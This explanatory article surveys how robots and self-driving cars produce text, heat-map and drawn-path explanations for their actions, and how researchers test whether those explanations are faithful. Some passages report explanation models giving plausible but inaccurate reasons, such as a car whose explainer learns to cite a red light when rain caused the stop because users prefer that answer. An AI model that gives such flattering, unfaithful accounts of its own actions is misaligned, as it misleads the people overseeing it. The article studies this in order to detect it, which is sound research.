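# Explanations that robots produce alongside their actions: text and visual justifications, and how their faithfulness is tested

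## What an explanation output is and what makes it faithful

Some robots and self-driving cars produce an explanation output along with each action. This may be a sentence that gives a reason, a highlighted region of the camera image, or a path drawn across the image. Developers add these outputs because neural networks now make many of the decisions, and nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading a network's numerical weights. An explanation output helps with this only if the reason it gives influenced the action. Researchers call this property faithfulness, and much of the difficulty in studying it is distinguishing it from similar properties.

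Suppose a car brakes before a crossing and its screen shows "because a pedestrian is crossing". The car's policy turned the camera images into braking. A policy is a learned program that maps a robot's observations, and any instruction it has received, to its next action. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that maps images and instructions to actions and is built on a model already trained on images and text. For a car, the action is usually a trajectory, a series of points to pass through over the next few seconds.

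VLAs learn from demonstrations, which are recordings that pair each observation with the action that followed. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes reasoning VLAs, which also learn to write a plan before acting because developers add written plans to the demonstrations. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that a policy generates before an action and uses to compute that action.

### Three ways to connect the sentence to the braking

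A self-driving car's explanation can be written after the car has decided what to do. One network computes the braking command, and a second network uses that command and the images to generate a sentence. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes a generator that takes in the controller's commands and was trained on sentences from people who had only watched the driving on video.

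Alternatively, the system can compute the sentence and the braking side by side. In *ADAPT* (2023), a single video encoder condenses the camera frames into a set of features. One output branch turns these features into control signals such as speed and course, and another turns them into a pair of sentences, for instance that the car is accelerating and that the lights have turned green. An earlier system, in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), also predicts an action and its explanation jointly. The explanations in its dataset are labels from a fixed list of 21. *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021) lists some of them, such as "Obstacle: person" for the action "stop/slow down". The 2020 paper claims that joint training exposes the network to the causal link between a red light and slowing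 down, but this seems too strong, because the training examples show only that the two labels occur together.

The third arrangement puts the text first. Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs from NVIDIA, works this way, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) describes the mechanism. A vision-language model writes a short causal account of the scene. In doing so it fills a cache, the store of intermediate results that a language model keeps for everything it has read and written so far. A separate network, the action expert, then decodes the trajectory from that cache. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, write the arrangement as two steps. With *x* for the scene (camera images, the car's recent motion and any text input such as a driving instruction), *c* for the generated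 text and *a* for the trajectory:

*c* ~ *p*(*c* | *x*), then *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*)

The model draws a text given the scene, and then a trajectory given both the text and the scene.

A passenger cannot tell from the braking or the displayed sentence which of the three arrangements a car uses. Each car has learned from examples in which a person on the road, a falling speed and a remark about pedestrians appear together, so all three brake and display the same words.

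### What can be right or wrong about the sentence

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a position paper on language-processing models, distinguishes two properties that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. When a separate generator has learned from explanations that people wrote, its text can easily be plausible without being faithful. The training makes the text convincing but, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, does not guarantee faithfulness.

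*A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a faulty car that stops whenever it rains. Users are happier to hear that it stopped for a red light. If their approval is used to train the model that writes the explanations, the model may learn to give the red-light explanation even when the car stopped because of rain.

The rain case also fails because there was no red light. Grounding is whether an explanation is true of the scene. Text-action agreement is whether the motion matches the intention in the text, so a car should slow down if its text says it will. Anyone with the video and the speed log can check both, but neither establishes faithfulness. Suppose the pedestrian really is crossing, but in front of a red light, and the policy brakes only for the light. The sentence about the pedestrian is convincing and grounded, and the car slows as it should, but the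 sentence gives the wrong reason for braking.

Papers do not always distinguish these terms. *Do What You Say* defines an "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as the mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome of the actions. In the terms above, this is a lack of agreement, and closing the gap would not show whether the plan produced the actions.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to rate how faithful an explanation is, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. They object for a similar reason to scoring explanations against reference answers written by people. A reference answer records what a person thinks the model should have considered, so a car that braked for the wrong reason would score well if it gave the reason a person expected. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness.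 Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlights look more sensible when the answer is correct, but the highlights would not reflect how the system reached its answer.

They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can nearly always find a case where the two differ. It is more useful to ask how faithful a model's explanations are, and on which tasks or kinds of input.

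Kim and colleagues distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state, from rationalisations, which justify its behaviour afterwards. A rationalisation gives a reason for a decision without access to the process behind it. The reason may be correct, but nothing in the way the system produced it makes that likely.

Reasoning traces raised a different problem, because a trace can also change how well the robot performs. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional when it improves performance and faithful when it reflects the process that selects the action. In language models, reasoning text has sometimes helped even when its content didn't matter. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, cite one experiment in which longer reasoning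 steps with no new information raised accuracy, and another in which a model solved algorithmic problems with meaningless filler in place of the steps. A developer who shows that a car drives better with reasoning traces has therefore shown that the reasoning is functional, but not that it is faithful.

### The common-cause problem

The car's text and its motion can agree without either influencing the other, because both depend on the same image. If a pedestrian in the image leads one part of the network to produce the sentence and another part to produce the braking, the pedestrian is what statisticians call a common cause, and the text and motion will agree at crossing after crossing.

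Bao and colleagues looked for this pattern in language models, with the instruction in place of the scene and the answer in place of the action. In a causal chain, the instruction determines the reasoning steps and the steps determine the answer. In a common-cause structure, the instruction determines the steps and the answer separately, so the steps explain an answer the model already has. In a mixed case, called full connection, the instruction and the steps both affect the answer.

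To find out which structure a model followed, the experimenters changed one element and held the other fixed. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, added long numbers correctly 78% of the time. When they replaced digits in its written working with random ones, accuracy was still 76%. When they left the working alone and suggested a wrong answer in the instruction, accuracy fell to 23%. GPT-3.5 is an old model and addition is a different task from driving, but the experiment shows that written steps can look like an orderly calculation even when the answer does not depend on them.

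The same thing has been found in simulated driving. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, compared three driving VLAs and found the highest text-action agreement in one called ORION. When they replaced ORION's text with hand-written substitutes, the only substitute that made the car brake more than usual was the one that called for acceleration. They attribute the high agreement to "independent co-response to the same visual input", which is the common-cause structure. ORION generates its text before its trajectory, so the problem can occur even when the text comes first.

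### Removing the pedestrian and editing the sentence

To test for more than agreement, researchers change one input or one intermediate step, hold the rest fixed and observe the effect. Two such interventions are possible in the example of the car at the crossing, and they test different things.

One test is to erase the pedestrian from the camera images and run the whole system again. If the car now drives on, the pedestrian mattered to the braking. If it still brakes, something else was enough to stop it, perhaps a red light or a learned habit of slowing at crossings, and the original explanation gave at best part of the reason. If the new explanation still cites the pedestrian, the system has a grounding problem. Foutter and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a car that changes lanes around a fallen tree and cites the blockage as its reason. Without the tree, a policy with faithful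 reasoning should carry straight on.

The other intervention changes the sentence but keeps the images the same. The experimenter replaces the model's sentence about the pedestrian with "the road is clear", and the model computes the trajectory from there. A change in the trajectory shows that the text influences it. The expected results below assume, for simplicity, that the pedestrian is the only reason to brake and that the original text was true of the scene.

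| How the system produces the text | Pedestrian removed from the images | Sentence replaced, images unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| After the action | Car drives on, sentence changes | Car brakes: the command came first |
| In parallel with the action | Car drives on, sentence changes | Car brakes: the text does not feed the action |
| Before the action, which relies on the text | Car drives on, sentence changes | Car drives on |
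| Before the action, which relies on the images | Car drives on, sentence changes | Car brakes |

Removing the pedestrian gives the same result in every row, so that test cannot distinguish a common cause from a causal chain. Editing the sentence can, but it does not show whether the pedestrian prompted the sentence. A model's actions might follow its text exactly even if the text is made up. Manalu and colleagues therefore ran both tests on driving VLAs. When they erased an object mentioned in a model's text, the new text no longer mentioned it, but the new trajectory did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text.

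The first two rows show that "faithful" can mean two things. A sentence written after the braking cannot have influenced it, but may still correctly name the pedestrian as the cause. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, that accuracy is evidence of faithfulness, though one correct sentence does not show that the generator identifies the real causes of the policy's actions in general. A reasoning trace must also affect the action, because its developers present it as a step towards it.

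A null result from the editing test is ambiguous. If the car still brakes when the text is changed to "the road is clear", the text may have no effect on its trajectory, or the sight of a person ahead may have outweighed text that would have affected the trajectory on an emptier road. Nguyen and colleagues say of their own method that a strong visual signal can hide a real contribution from the text.

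### Why writing the text first is not enough

In the expression *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*), the trajectory depends on both the text and the scene, so it can draw on the words about the pedestrian and also directly on the pixels that show the pedestrian. Training to match human driving does not by itself favour using the words. If the images and the car's current speed are enough to predict what a human driver did, the network can reach a low error while giving its own text almost no weight. Foutter and colleagues base a formal definition of faithfulness on this point, noting that a policy may generate a fully consistent trace but compute its action without using that trace.

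How much a language model relies on the text it writes therefore has to be measured, and it varies even within a single model. In *Correlation or Causation* (2025), Fu, Bao and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments with newer models. Corrupting GPT-4's written working left its accuracy at addition above 99%, but cut its accuracy at multiplication from 82% to 4%. GPT-4 used the same format for both tasks, but the steps mattered only for multiplication, which it could not do without them. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long stretch of "thinking" and then a shorter set of steps. Corrupting the steps cut its accuracy at addition from nearly 100% to 28%, while corrupting the thinking hardly changed it. Fu and colleagues attribute the stronger link between steps and answer to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and suspect that most models do a mixture of reasoning and explaining.

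For driving, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the reasoning text lowered planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own state and route lowered them a great deal. It concludes that the reasoning is a by-product of training. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from comparing models trained on different information. As Manalu and colleagues object, such a comparison cannot show whether a single trained model's trajectory depends on the content of its reasoning text.

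Jacovi and Goldberg advised treating the apparent self-explanation of designs such as text-first policies as a claim until someone has tested it. One could make the action depend on the text by letting the action expert see only the text. The action would then have to rely on the sentence about the pedestrian, but also on every mistaken sentence, with no image to correct it. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* cites a finding that fewer than half of one driving VLA's traces match the scene.

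## Highlighted image regions and drawn paths

The car at the crossing could explain its braking with an image instead of a sentence. Its screen might tint the pedestrian red in the camera image to mark what supposedly led to the braking, or show the car's planned path as a line that stops short of the crossing. As with a sentence, it is hard to tell whether what the passenger sees influenced the action at all.

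### From camera image to heat map

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) presents a steering controller that produces its highlights while computing the steering command. The controller shrinks each camera frame to 80 by 160 pixels and passes it through a convolutional network, which applies small learned filters across the picture. This produces a grid of 10 by 20 cells, each holding 64 numbers, called image features, that represent the filters' responses at that location. The grid keeps the layout of the frame, so the features of a pedestrian on the left stay in the cells on the left.

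A small scoring network then gives each cell a score, using the cell's features and a memory of earlier frames. A function called softmax turns the 200 scores into weights:

*α*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of cell *i* and *α*ᵢ is its weight. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one, so one cell can gain weight only if others lose it. In the usual design, the network multiplies each cell's features *x*ᵢ by the cell's weight and adds up the results:

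*y* = Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

A cell with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to *y*, and later layers compute the command from *y*. Kim and Canny kept the 200 weighted sets of features side by side instead of adding them together, and found that this made the steering considerably more accurate. Their controller outputs the inverse of the turning radius, which a formula converts to a steering angle using the car's speed.

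To draw the heat map, they enlarged the grid of weights eightfold to cover the frame again, then blurred the result. The map showed high weights on lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead.

Unlike a sentence written after the decision, an attention map of this kind displays numbers that the controller uses. However, a weight only measures how strongly the network passes on a cell's features, not what the later layers do with them. Kim and Canny point out that the attention step has to pass on everything that might matter, and the later layers then determine what does. Their example is a network that puts weight on trees and bushes because they stand where road signs often stand.

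### Masking each highlighted region

Kim and Canny therefore added a second stage, causal filtering, which removes regions from the map shown to the passenger if they have little effect on the steering. It scatters 500 random points over the frames, more densely where the attention weights are high. A clustering algorithm groups points that are close together in space and time, and the program outlines each group. To test a region's effect, the program sets every pixel inside its outline to zero, runs the controller again and measures how much worse the steering prediction becomes.

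The filter discarded 62% of the highlighted regions on a driving dataset from the company Comma.ai and 58% on one from a Hyundai research centre. Kim and Canny do not report what share of the highlighted area it removed, which could be higher or lower. Still, a passenger who trusted the unfiltered map would have been wrong about more than half of its regions.

The filter can also discard regions that matter. If the controller can keep its lane using either the left or the right lane marking, masking either one changes little because the other is still visible, so the filter would remove both. The filter also measures the loss of accuracy rather than the change in the command. If a misleading shadow pulls the steering away from the human driver's choice, masking it would improve accuracy, so the filter would treat the shadow as irrelevant even though it influences the command.

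### Maps computed after the decision

Many networks have no attention layer that a developer could display. Developers can instead use saliency methods, which analyse a trained network without changing how it computes its output. These methods commonly work in one of two ways.

Gradient methods measure how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If *S*(*x*) is the network's output for image *x*, the map is the derivative ∂*S*/∂*x*, and the pixels with the largest values appear brightest. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several variants. GradCAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, which gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it moves back through the network, and its maps look sharper.

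Occlusion methods hide part of the image, run the network again and record how much the output changes. They may cover a patch in grey, blur it, or paint over an object in the background colour. This comes closer to answering what a passenger would ask, because it can test the effect of removing a pedestrian rather than slightly brightening their coat. It is also slower, since every hidden patch requires another run.

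Adebayo and colleagues worried that people were choosing among these methods by how convincing the maps looked. They proposed two checks, the first of which compares a trained network's maps with those for the same network after its learned weights are replaced with random ones. A network's weights store what it has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be showing anything the network learned. They randomised the weights of image classifiers cumulatively, layer by layer from the output end, and also in one layer at a time with the others left intact.

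The second check compares maps from two networks, one trained on correct labels and the other on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of its training examples. Shuffling removes any real connection between image and label, so the second network's maps should differ from the first's.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. The sign of the values in their maps changed almost as soon as the randomisation began, but the outline of a bird in the test image stayed visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which finds outlines without a trained network. Its output closely resembled some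 of the saliency maps, so a map can trace a pedestrian neatly just because pedestrians have clear edges.

The evidence against particular methods is weaker than the evidence against judging maps by eye. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight randomisation test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, because its maps highlighted the object that mattered and differed visibly from the maps for a random network. When an image shows a single object on an empty background, any method that picks out objects will highlight the right one, whether or not the network has learned anything. The result of the check therefore depends on the task. Passing it also doesn't show that a map is faithful, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong region.

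### What a viewer reads into a highlight

A highlight marks a place in the image but doesn't show how the system interpreted it. If the pedestrian is highlighted in red, the passenger infers that the car recognised a person, expected the person to keep walking, and braked. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this kind of explanation for agents that play video games, which are programs that have learned a policy through trial and reward.

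They first looked at how researchers had used saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 relied on the maps to make claims about agents' behaviour, 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims went beyond where the agent was looking and proposed what it had learned. Only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues tested a well-known claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim at tunnels. In this game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight it. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, tunnel included. If an agent had learned about tunnels in general, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the highlighting weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore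 it. Because the highlighting depended on the tunnel's position, the general claim about aiming at tunnels did not hold up.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's own character. The researchers altered the score in four ways, such as fixing it for the whole game or replacing it with random numbers at intervals. The agent earned less reward, and the loss varied with the alteration, so the score did influence its play. But the maps looked much the same in every case, and the correlation between the change in the map and the change in reward ranged from only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps could show a viewer that the score mattered, but they would not have warned when the agent was about to play badly.

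In the third case, enemies near the player seemed to be highlighted more brightly, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. The researchers refuted this without an intervention, by measuring distance and brightness over 1,000 frames and finding no consistent relationship. Moving the enemies closer or further away also made almost no difference.

Atrey and colleagues edited the state of the game and had the game render the new image. Occlusion changes the pixels directly, which can produce an image the game would never show, and a network's response to such an image may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour. The same objection applies to Kim and Canny's masks, because real roads do not contain straight-sided patches of pure black. Images from a real camera have no game state to edit, so researchers have to choose between crude masks and laborious methods of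 realistically removing an object such as a pedestrian.

These experiments used two games and one kind of agent. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

### The dispute over attention

Unlike saliency maps, attention weights are used by the network to compute its output. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that this does not make them more reliable as explanations, and a reply followed within months. Both sides studied text classifiers that give each word a weight, such as networks that decide whether a film review is positive.

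Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, divided Jain and Wallace's case against attention as an explanation into two arguments. The first was that attention should agree with other measures of importance if it is an explanation. Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. Those two measures agreed well with each other, but attention agreed with neither. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this argument convincing and did not contest it.

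The second argument was that the attention weights are not unique. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights in trained networks, first by shuffling them and then by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals. The predictions barely changed. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if a network makes the same prediction about a review when its attention is on quite different words, the original weights cannot faithfully explain the prediction.

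Wiegreffe and Pinter made two objections. First, a network computes its attention weights with components trained together with the rest of it. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any network would produce those weights. Second, an explanation does not have to be the only possible one. The film reviews average 179 words and word fragments, which the network reduces to a single number, and a great many weightings of 179 items can give the same number.

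In one experiment, they forced the network to give every word equal weight. It classified two sets of news articles almost as well as it did with learned weights, scoring 0.960 against 0.964 on one and 0.934 against 0.942 on the other, where 1 is perfect. Because learned attention added so little on these tasks, they were a poor place to test whether it explains the network's decisions.

In another experiment, they gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. This network scored 0.404 at recognising diabetes from hospital discharge notes with equal weights, 0.699 with its own learned weights and 0.753 with weights from the original network. The original weights therefore carried information about which words matter. They also managed to train complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. These weights differed from the originals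 less than those Jain and Wallace had found, and the simple network scored only 0.503 with them on the diabetes task. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

The two sides were partly using different standards. Jain and Wallace wanted the weights to be the reason for the output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted weights that gave one meaningful account of it. Later work has mostly qualified the claim. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a deletion test by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of importance and observed how soon the decision flipped. Ranking words by attention combined with its gradient predicted the flip better than ranking by attention alone. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites an overview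 of the debate, which concluded that attention's usefulness as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

The equal-weights experiment is a reason to re-examine the steering controller. Kim and Canny compared it with an otherwise identical network without attention to show that attention does no harm. The table gives the mean steering error on test data, in degrees. The range for attention covers three settings of a parameter that spreads the weights more widely over the image.

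| Dataset | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 2.58 | 2.44 to 2.56 |
| Hyundai centre | 1.57 | 1.18 to 1.25 |
| Udacity | 4.15 | 4.15 to 4.19 |

Attention clearly helped only on the Hyundai data, which is about one hour of motorway driving. On the other two datasets, the network could evidently steer about as well without it. Removing attention is a larger change than fixing the weights, so the experiments are not quite the same, but this result is still a reason to be cautious about what those attention maps explain.

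### Attention and influence in VLAs

In a VLA, image information can reach the action by more than one route. The model divides the image into patches, and the patches and the words of the instruction exchange information over many layers before the model computes an action. A heat map of the attention from the action to the image shows only the last step of this process.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, studied attention in two VLAs for robot arms, OpenVLA and π0.5, on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The heat maps looked sensible. The patch with the most attention lay on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time in OpenVLA and 63% of the time in π0.5, although those regions received a slightly larger share of total attention in π0.5 than in OpenVLA. When π0.5 had to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, its attention moved from the stove to the pot as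 the task progressed.

They then blocked only the attention from the action to the image. π0.5's success rate fell to between 0% and 4%. OpenVLA failed almost completely on the longest tasks, but on three other sets of tasks it still succeeded 16%, 44% and 32.5% of the time, compared with about 75% normally. It still succeeded because the instruction's words had already absorbed information from the image in earlier layers. A heat map of OpenVLA's last step leaves out this indirect information, which is sometimes enough to complete the task.

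Masking parts of the image produced results that differed from the heat maps. Painting over the target object with background lowered π0.5's success rate by 76 percentage points on average. Masking the robot lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 69 points, compared with 48 for masking the target. Masking the background also lowered the average success rate of every model tested, even though the two models' heat maps showed attention mostly on the robot and the objects.

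Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, turned this kind of masking into a measurement of how far a VLA relies on things that should not matter. They apply many random masks to the camera images, blur whatever each mask hides, and record the action that the policy then predicts. The score of an image region *i* is

(1 / *N*(1 − *p*)) Σₖ (1 − *m*ᵢₖ) ‖*a*ₖ − *a*‖²

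where *N* is the number of masks and *p* is the probability that a region stays visible. The term *m*ᵢₖ is 1 if mask *k* leaves region *i* visible and 0 if it hides it, *a*ₖ is the action predicted under mask *k*, and *a* is the action predicted from the clear image. Only the masks that hide region *i* contribute, so the score is the average amount by which the action moves when that region is hidden.

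A single mask cannot show which of the regions it hides affected the action. If it covers the gripper and a patch of wall together, and the action changes, both are credited with the change. Other masks hide the wall but not the gripper, and since the action hardly changes under these, the wall's average score falls. Random masks also help with the problem of the two lane markings, because some of them hide both at once. Even a region with no influence scores above zero, because some masks hide it along with regions that do have influence, so only the ranking of the regions is informative.

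The second step checks where the most influential regions lie. The experiments took place in a simulator, which can label every pixel as part of the robot, as a task object or its support, or as irrelevant, such as a wall, a reflection or an object not involved in the task. Zhang and colleagues take the top 10% of regions by score and compute the share that is irrelevant, which they call the nuisance mass ratio. If 30 of the 100 most influential regions are on the wall, the ratio is 0.3. For an ideal policy, it would be close to zero.

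After training on 18 manipulation tasks, π0.5 was tested on those and on 23 new ones, with 25 attempts at each task for each of five random seeds. It succeeded in 59% of attempts at the familiar tasks and 24% at the new ones. Across all the tasks, the nuisance mass ratio had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, meaning the robot tended to fail more often where irrelevant regions had more influence.

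This correlation is strong, but there are two reasons to interpret it cautiously. It is the highest of five, computed with cutoffs from the top 1% to the top 20%, although the others were only somewhat weaker. It also combines familiar and new tasks. An unfamiliar object could make the robot fail and, separately, make its predictions sensitive to everything in view, so the ratio would reflect unfamiliarity rather than cause the failure. Showing that reliance on the background causes failure would require reducing that reliance and checking whether the robot succeeds more often. The ratio could be a useful warning sign either way.

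Zhang and colleagues also compared their maps with attention maps. They altered the texture or geometry of irrelevant regions, or pasted patches onto them, and checked whether larger changes in the action came with larger changes in the map. The correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for their score, against 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention. This test somewhat favours their score, which is itself calculated from changes in the predicted action. Even so, attention was only moderately informative about what moved the arm.

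With 100 masks, one map takes 5.2 seconds, about 66 times as long as computing an action, so the method suits analysis afterwards but not a display on a working robot. Outside a simulator, another model would have to label the irrelevant regions, and it would make mistakes. The score also assumes there is one sensible action at each moment. If the arm could go round an obstacle on either side, hiding an unimportant patch might switch it from left to right and produce a very large score.

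Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the masks with a gradient calculation to make the method faster. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this approach. It measured the effects of intervening on a model's internal activations and compared them with a gradient-based estimate, though for instructions rather than images. The estimate was close for one VLA, GR00T N1.7, but poor for π0.5, especially in the early layers. Zhang and colleagues also studied π0.5, so they would need to check any shortcut against the full set of masks.

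### Boxes, paths and predicted images

Heat maps mark the supposed cause of an action, while other visual outputs show what the system is about to do or which object it is about to use. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving systems, lists boxes around objects, cropped images, sketched trajectories and predicted future frames. It argues that these have an advantage over text, which can mention a nearby van but loses the exact distances, the lane layout and what the van blocks from view.

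The simplest visual claim is a box marking where an object is. Some robots include box coordinates in their reasoning traces. Anyone with the image can test grounding by checking whether the box fits the object, but a box around the right cup does not show that the arm's motion depended on the box.

*MolmoAct* (2025) presents a robot policy that estimates the depth of the scene and draws the gripper's predicted path on the camera image before it outputs an action. A person can see the path before the arm moves and can draw a different one to redirect the arm. If something hides the gripper from the front camera, the predicted path and the robot's performance both get worse. The model also represents depth with only 100 tokens (the units it reads and writes), which is too coarse for delicate work.

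Other systems predict an image. *CoT-VLA* (2025) describes a model that first generates a subgoal image, a picture of how the scene should look a little later. It then generates a short sequence of actions to get there. If the instruction is to put a cup on a plate, the image might show the gripper closed around the cup. One advantage is that the model can learn to predict images from ordinary videos of people in kitchens, which contain no robot actions. *dVLA* (2025) generates a subgoal image and a written plan together, before the action.

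*FutureSightDrive* (2025) applies the idea to cars. The model predicts a future view of the road, then works out a trajectory that leads from the current view to the predicted one, which engineers call inverse dynamics. At the crossing, the predicted view might show the pedestrian further along and the car still behind the line.

*DualCoT-VLA* (2026) takes a newer approach, training some of the model's internal states to match the features of a separate network that estimates depth. Although the model can convert its hidden language reasoning into text on request, it produces no picture. The hidden visual states may help the robot act, but they are not an explanation output in the sense used here because an observer can't see them.

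### Comparing the drawn path with the motion

A drawn path is easier to check than a sentence because it is already a set of positions. The gripper moves in three dimensions and the line lies in a flat image, so the first step is to calculate where each recorded position of the gripper would appear in the camera image. This requires knowing where the camera is and how its lens projects the scene. The next step is to mark the same number of points, *n*, along both paths and average the distance between each pair:

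*D* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖*q*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ‖

where *q*ᵢ is a point on the drawn path and *r*ᵢ is the matching point on the path that the gripper took. Driving researchers use the same calculation to compare a predicted trajectory with a human driver's, and call the result average displacement error.

*D* can be small even when the arm's movement differs greatly from the drawn path. Movement directly towards or away from the camera barely shows in the image, so an arm can follow the drawn path closely there and still stop short of the cup. A policy that redraws its path several times a second will also stay near the latest version almost by definition, even if it drifts far from the one a person saw at the start. A fair test compares the earlier drawn path with everything the arm did afterwards, or at least reports how often the path was redrawn.

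Predicted images are harder to score. A subgoal image can be saved and compared with what the camera records at the moment it was meant to show. It makes more sense to compare the positions of the gripper and the objects than to compare pixels, because most of a kitchen stays the same while an arm moves. Two images can match in nearly every pixel even if only one shows the gripper holding the cup. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* raises a related objection that realistic predictions of traffic can look right but misrepresent the geometry or the behaviour of other drivers that a safe plan depends on.

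A close match shows that the drawing and the motion agree, but the common-cause problem applies here just as it does to text, and may be worse. Developers can create the training example for a drawn path by marking where the gripper went in a demonstration, and the example for a subgoal image by taking a later frame from the same recording. The drawing and the action then come from the same motion, so they would match even if the model had learned to predict each separately.

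To test whether a robot follows the path it draws, one would change the path and hold the camera image fixed, as with the sentence about the clear road. MolmoAct's steering feature shows that the robot can follow a line drawn by a person, but not whether it follows the lines it draws for itself. *MolmoAct* explains that the person's line reaches the model as marks on the camera image, and that the model has learned to compute an action directly from the marked image. It skips the reasoning about depth and path that it performs when it works alone. Testing whether that reasoning affects the action would require replacing the model's own predicted path after the model generates it and before it computes the action.

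The same could be done with a subgoal image, by replacing a picture of the gripper at the cup with one of it at the bowl. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* treats whether predicted futures causally improve driving decisions as the key open question. Removing the prediction step and comparing scores would show only whether the step is functional. Swapping the image tests the content, but a null result would be ambiguous, as it is with edited text. If the arm still goes to the cup, the model may be ignoring all subgoal images, or only those that could not follow from the current scene, such as one showing the gripper at a bowl too far away to reach in time.

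## Text generated after or beside the decision

A sentence can state why a car braked, whereas a highlighted pedestrian or a drawn path leaves the viewer to infer the reason. Developers can train a network to write such sentences using reasons that people have given, without knowing how the driving policy makes decisions. The resulting text is usually fluent, but making it reflect the policy's own decision is much harder.

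### Reasons borrowed from players

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, proposed that an autonomous system should explain an action as a person would if that person had performed it. They accepted that such an explanation need not reflect how the system made its decision. They had twelve people think aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. This gave 225 actions paired with spoken reasons. The researchers turned these pairs into a grammar, a set of rules that produces similar sentences for any situation in the game, and trained a network to reproduce its output.

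The network received the state of the game before the move, the move, and the state after it. The state after the move could not have influenced the decision, because it did not exist yet. On three maps, 69% to 80% of the network's sentences matched the correct rule of the grammar, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. The researchers then showed 53 people three robots that behaved identically. One gave rationalisations, one announced its moves and one displayed numbers. Participants ranked the robot that gave rationalisations first most often. One said it let them "get into" the robot's mind, although a rationalisation is not guaranteed to reflect how the robot made its decision.

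*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), a later and larger study, collected over 2,000 spoken reasons from 60 players and compared two text generators. One received only the 7 by 7 squares around the frog, a view similar to one that a learning agent could play well with. The other received the whole board. When asked which style gave them more confidence in the agent, 48 people chose the whole-board generator and 15 chose the other. So people had more confidence in the agent when the explanations drew on information it would not have needed. The moves in the videos came from human players, so the study could not test whether the explanations matched a program's decisions.

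### A text generator attached to a frozen controller

Kim and colleagues wanted their driving explanations to draw on the controller's internal state. Their controller takes the four latest camera frames and reduces them to a 12-by-20 grid of cells with 64 features each. Much like the steering controller of the previous year, it gives each cell an attention weight, but it sums the weighted features into a single vector for each moment. It predicts an acceleration and a change of course from this vector and a memory of earlier moments.

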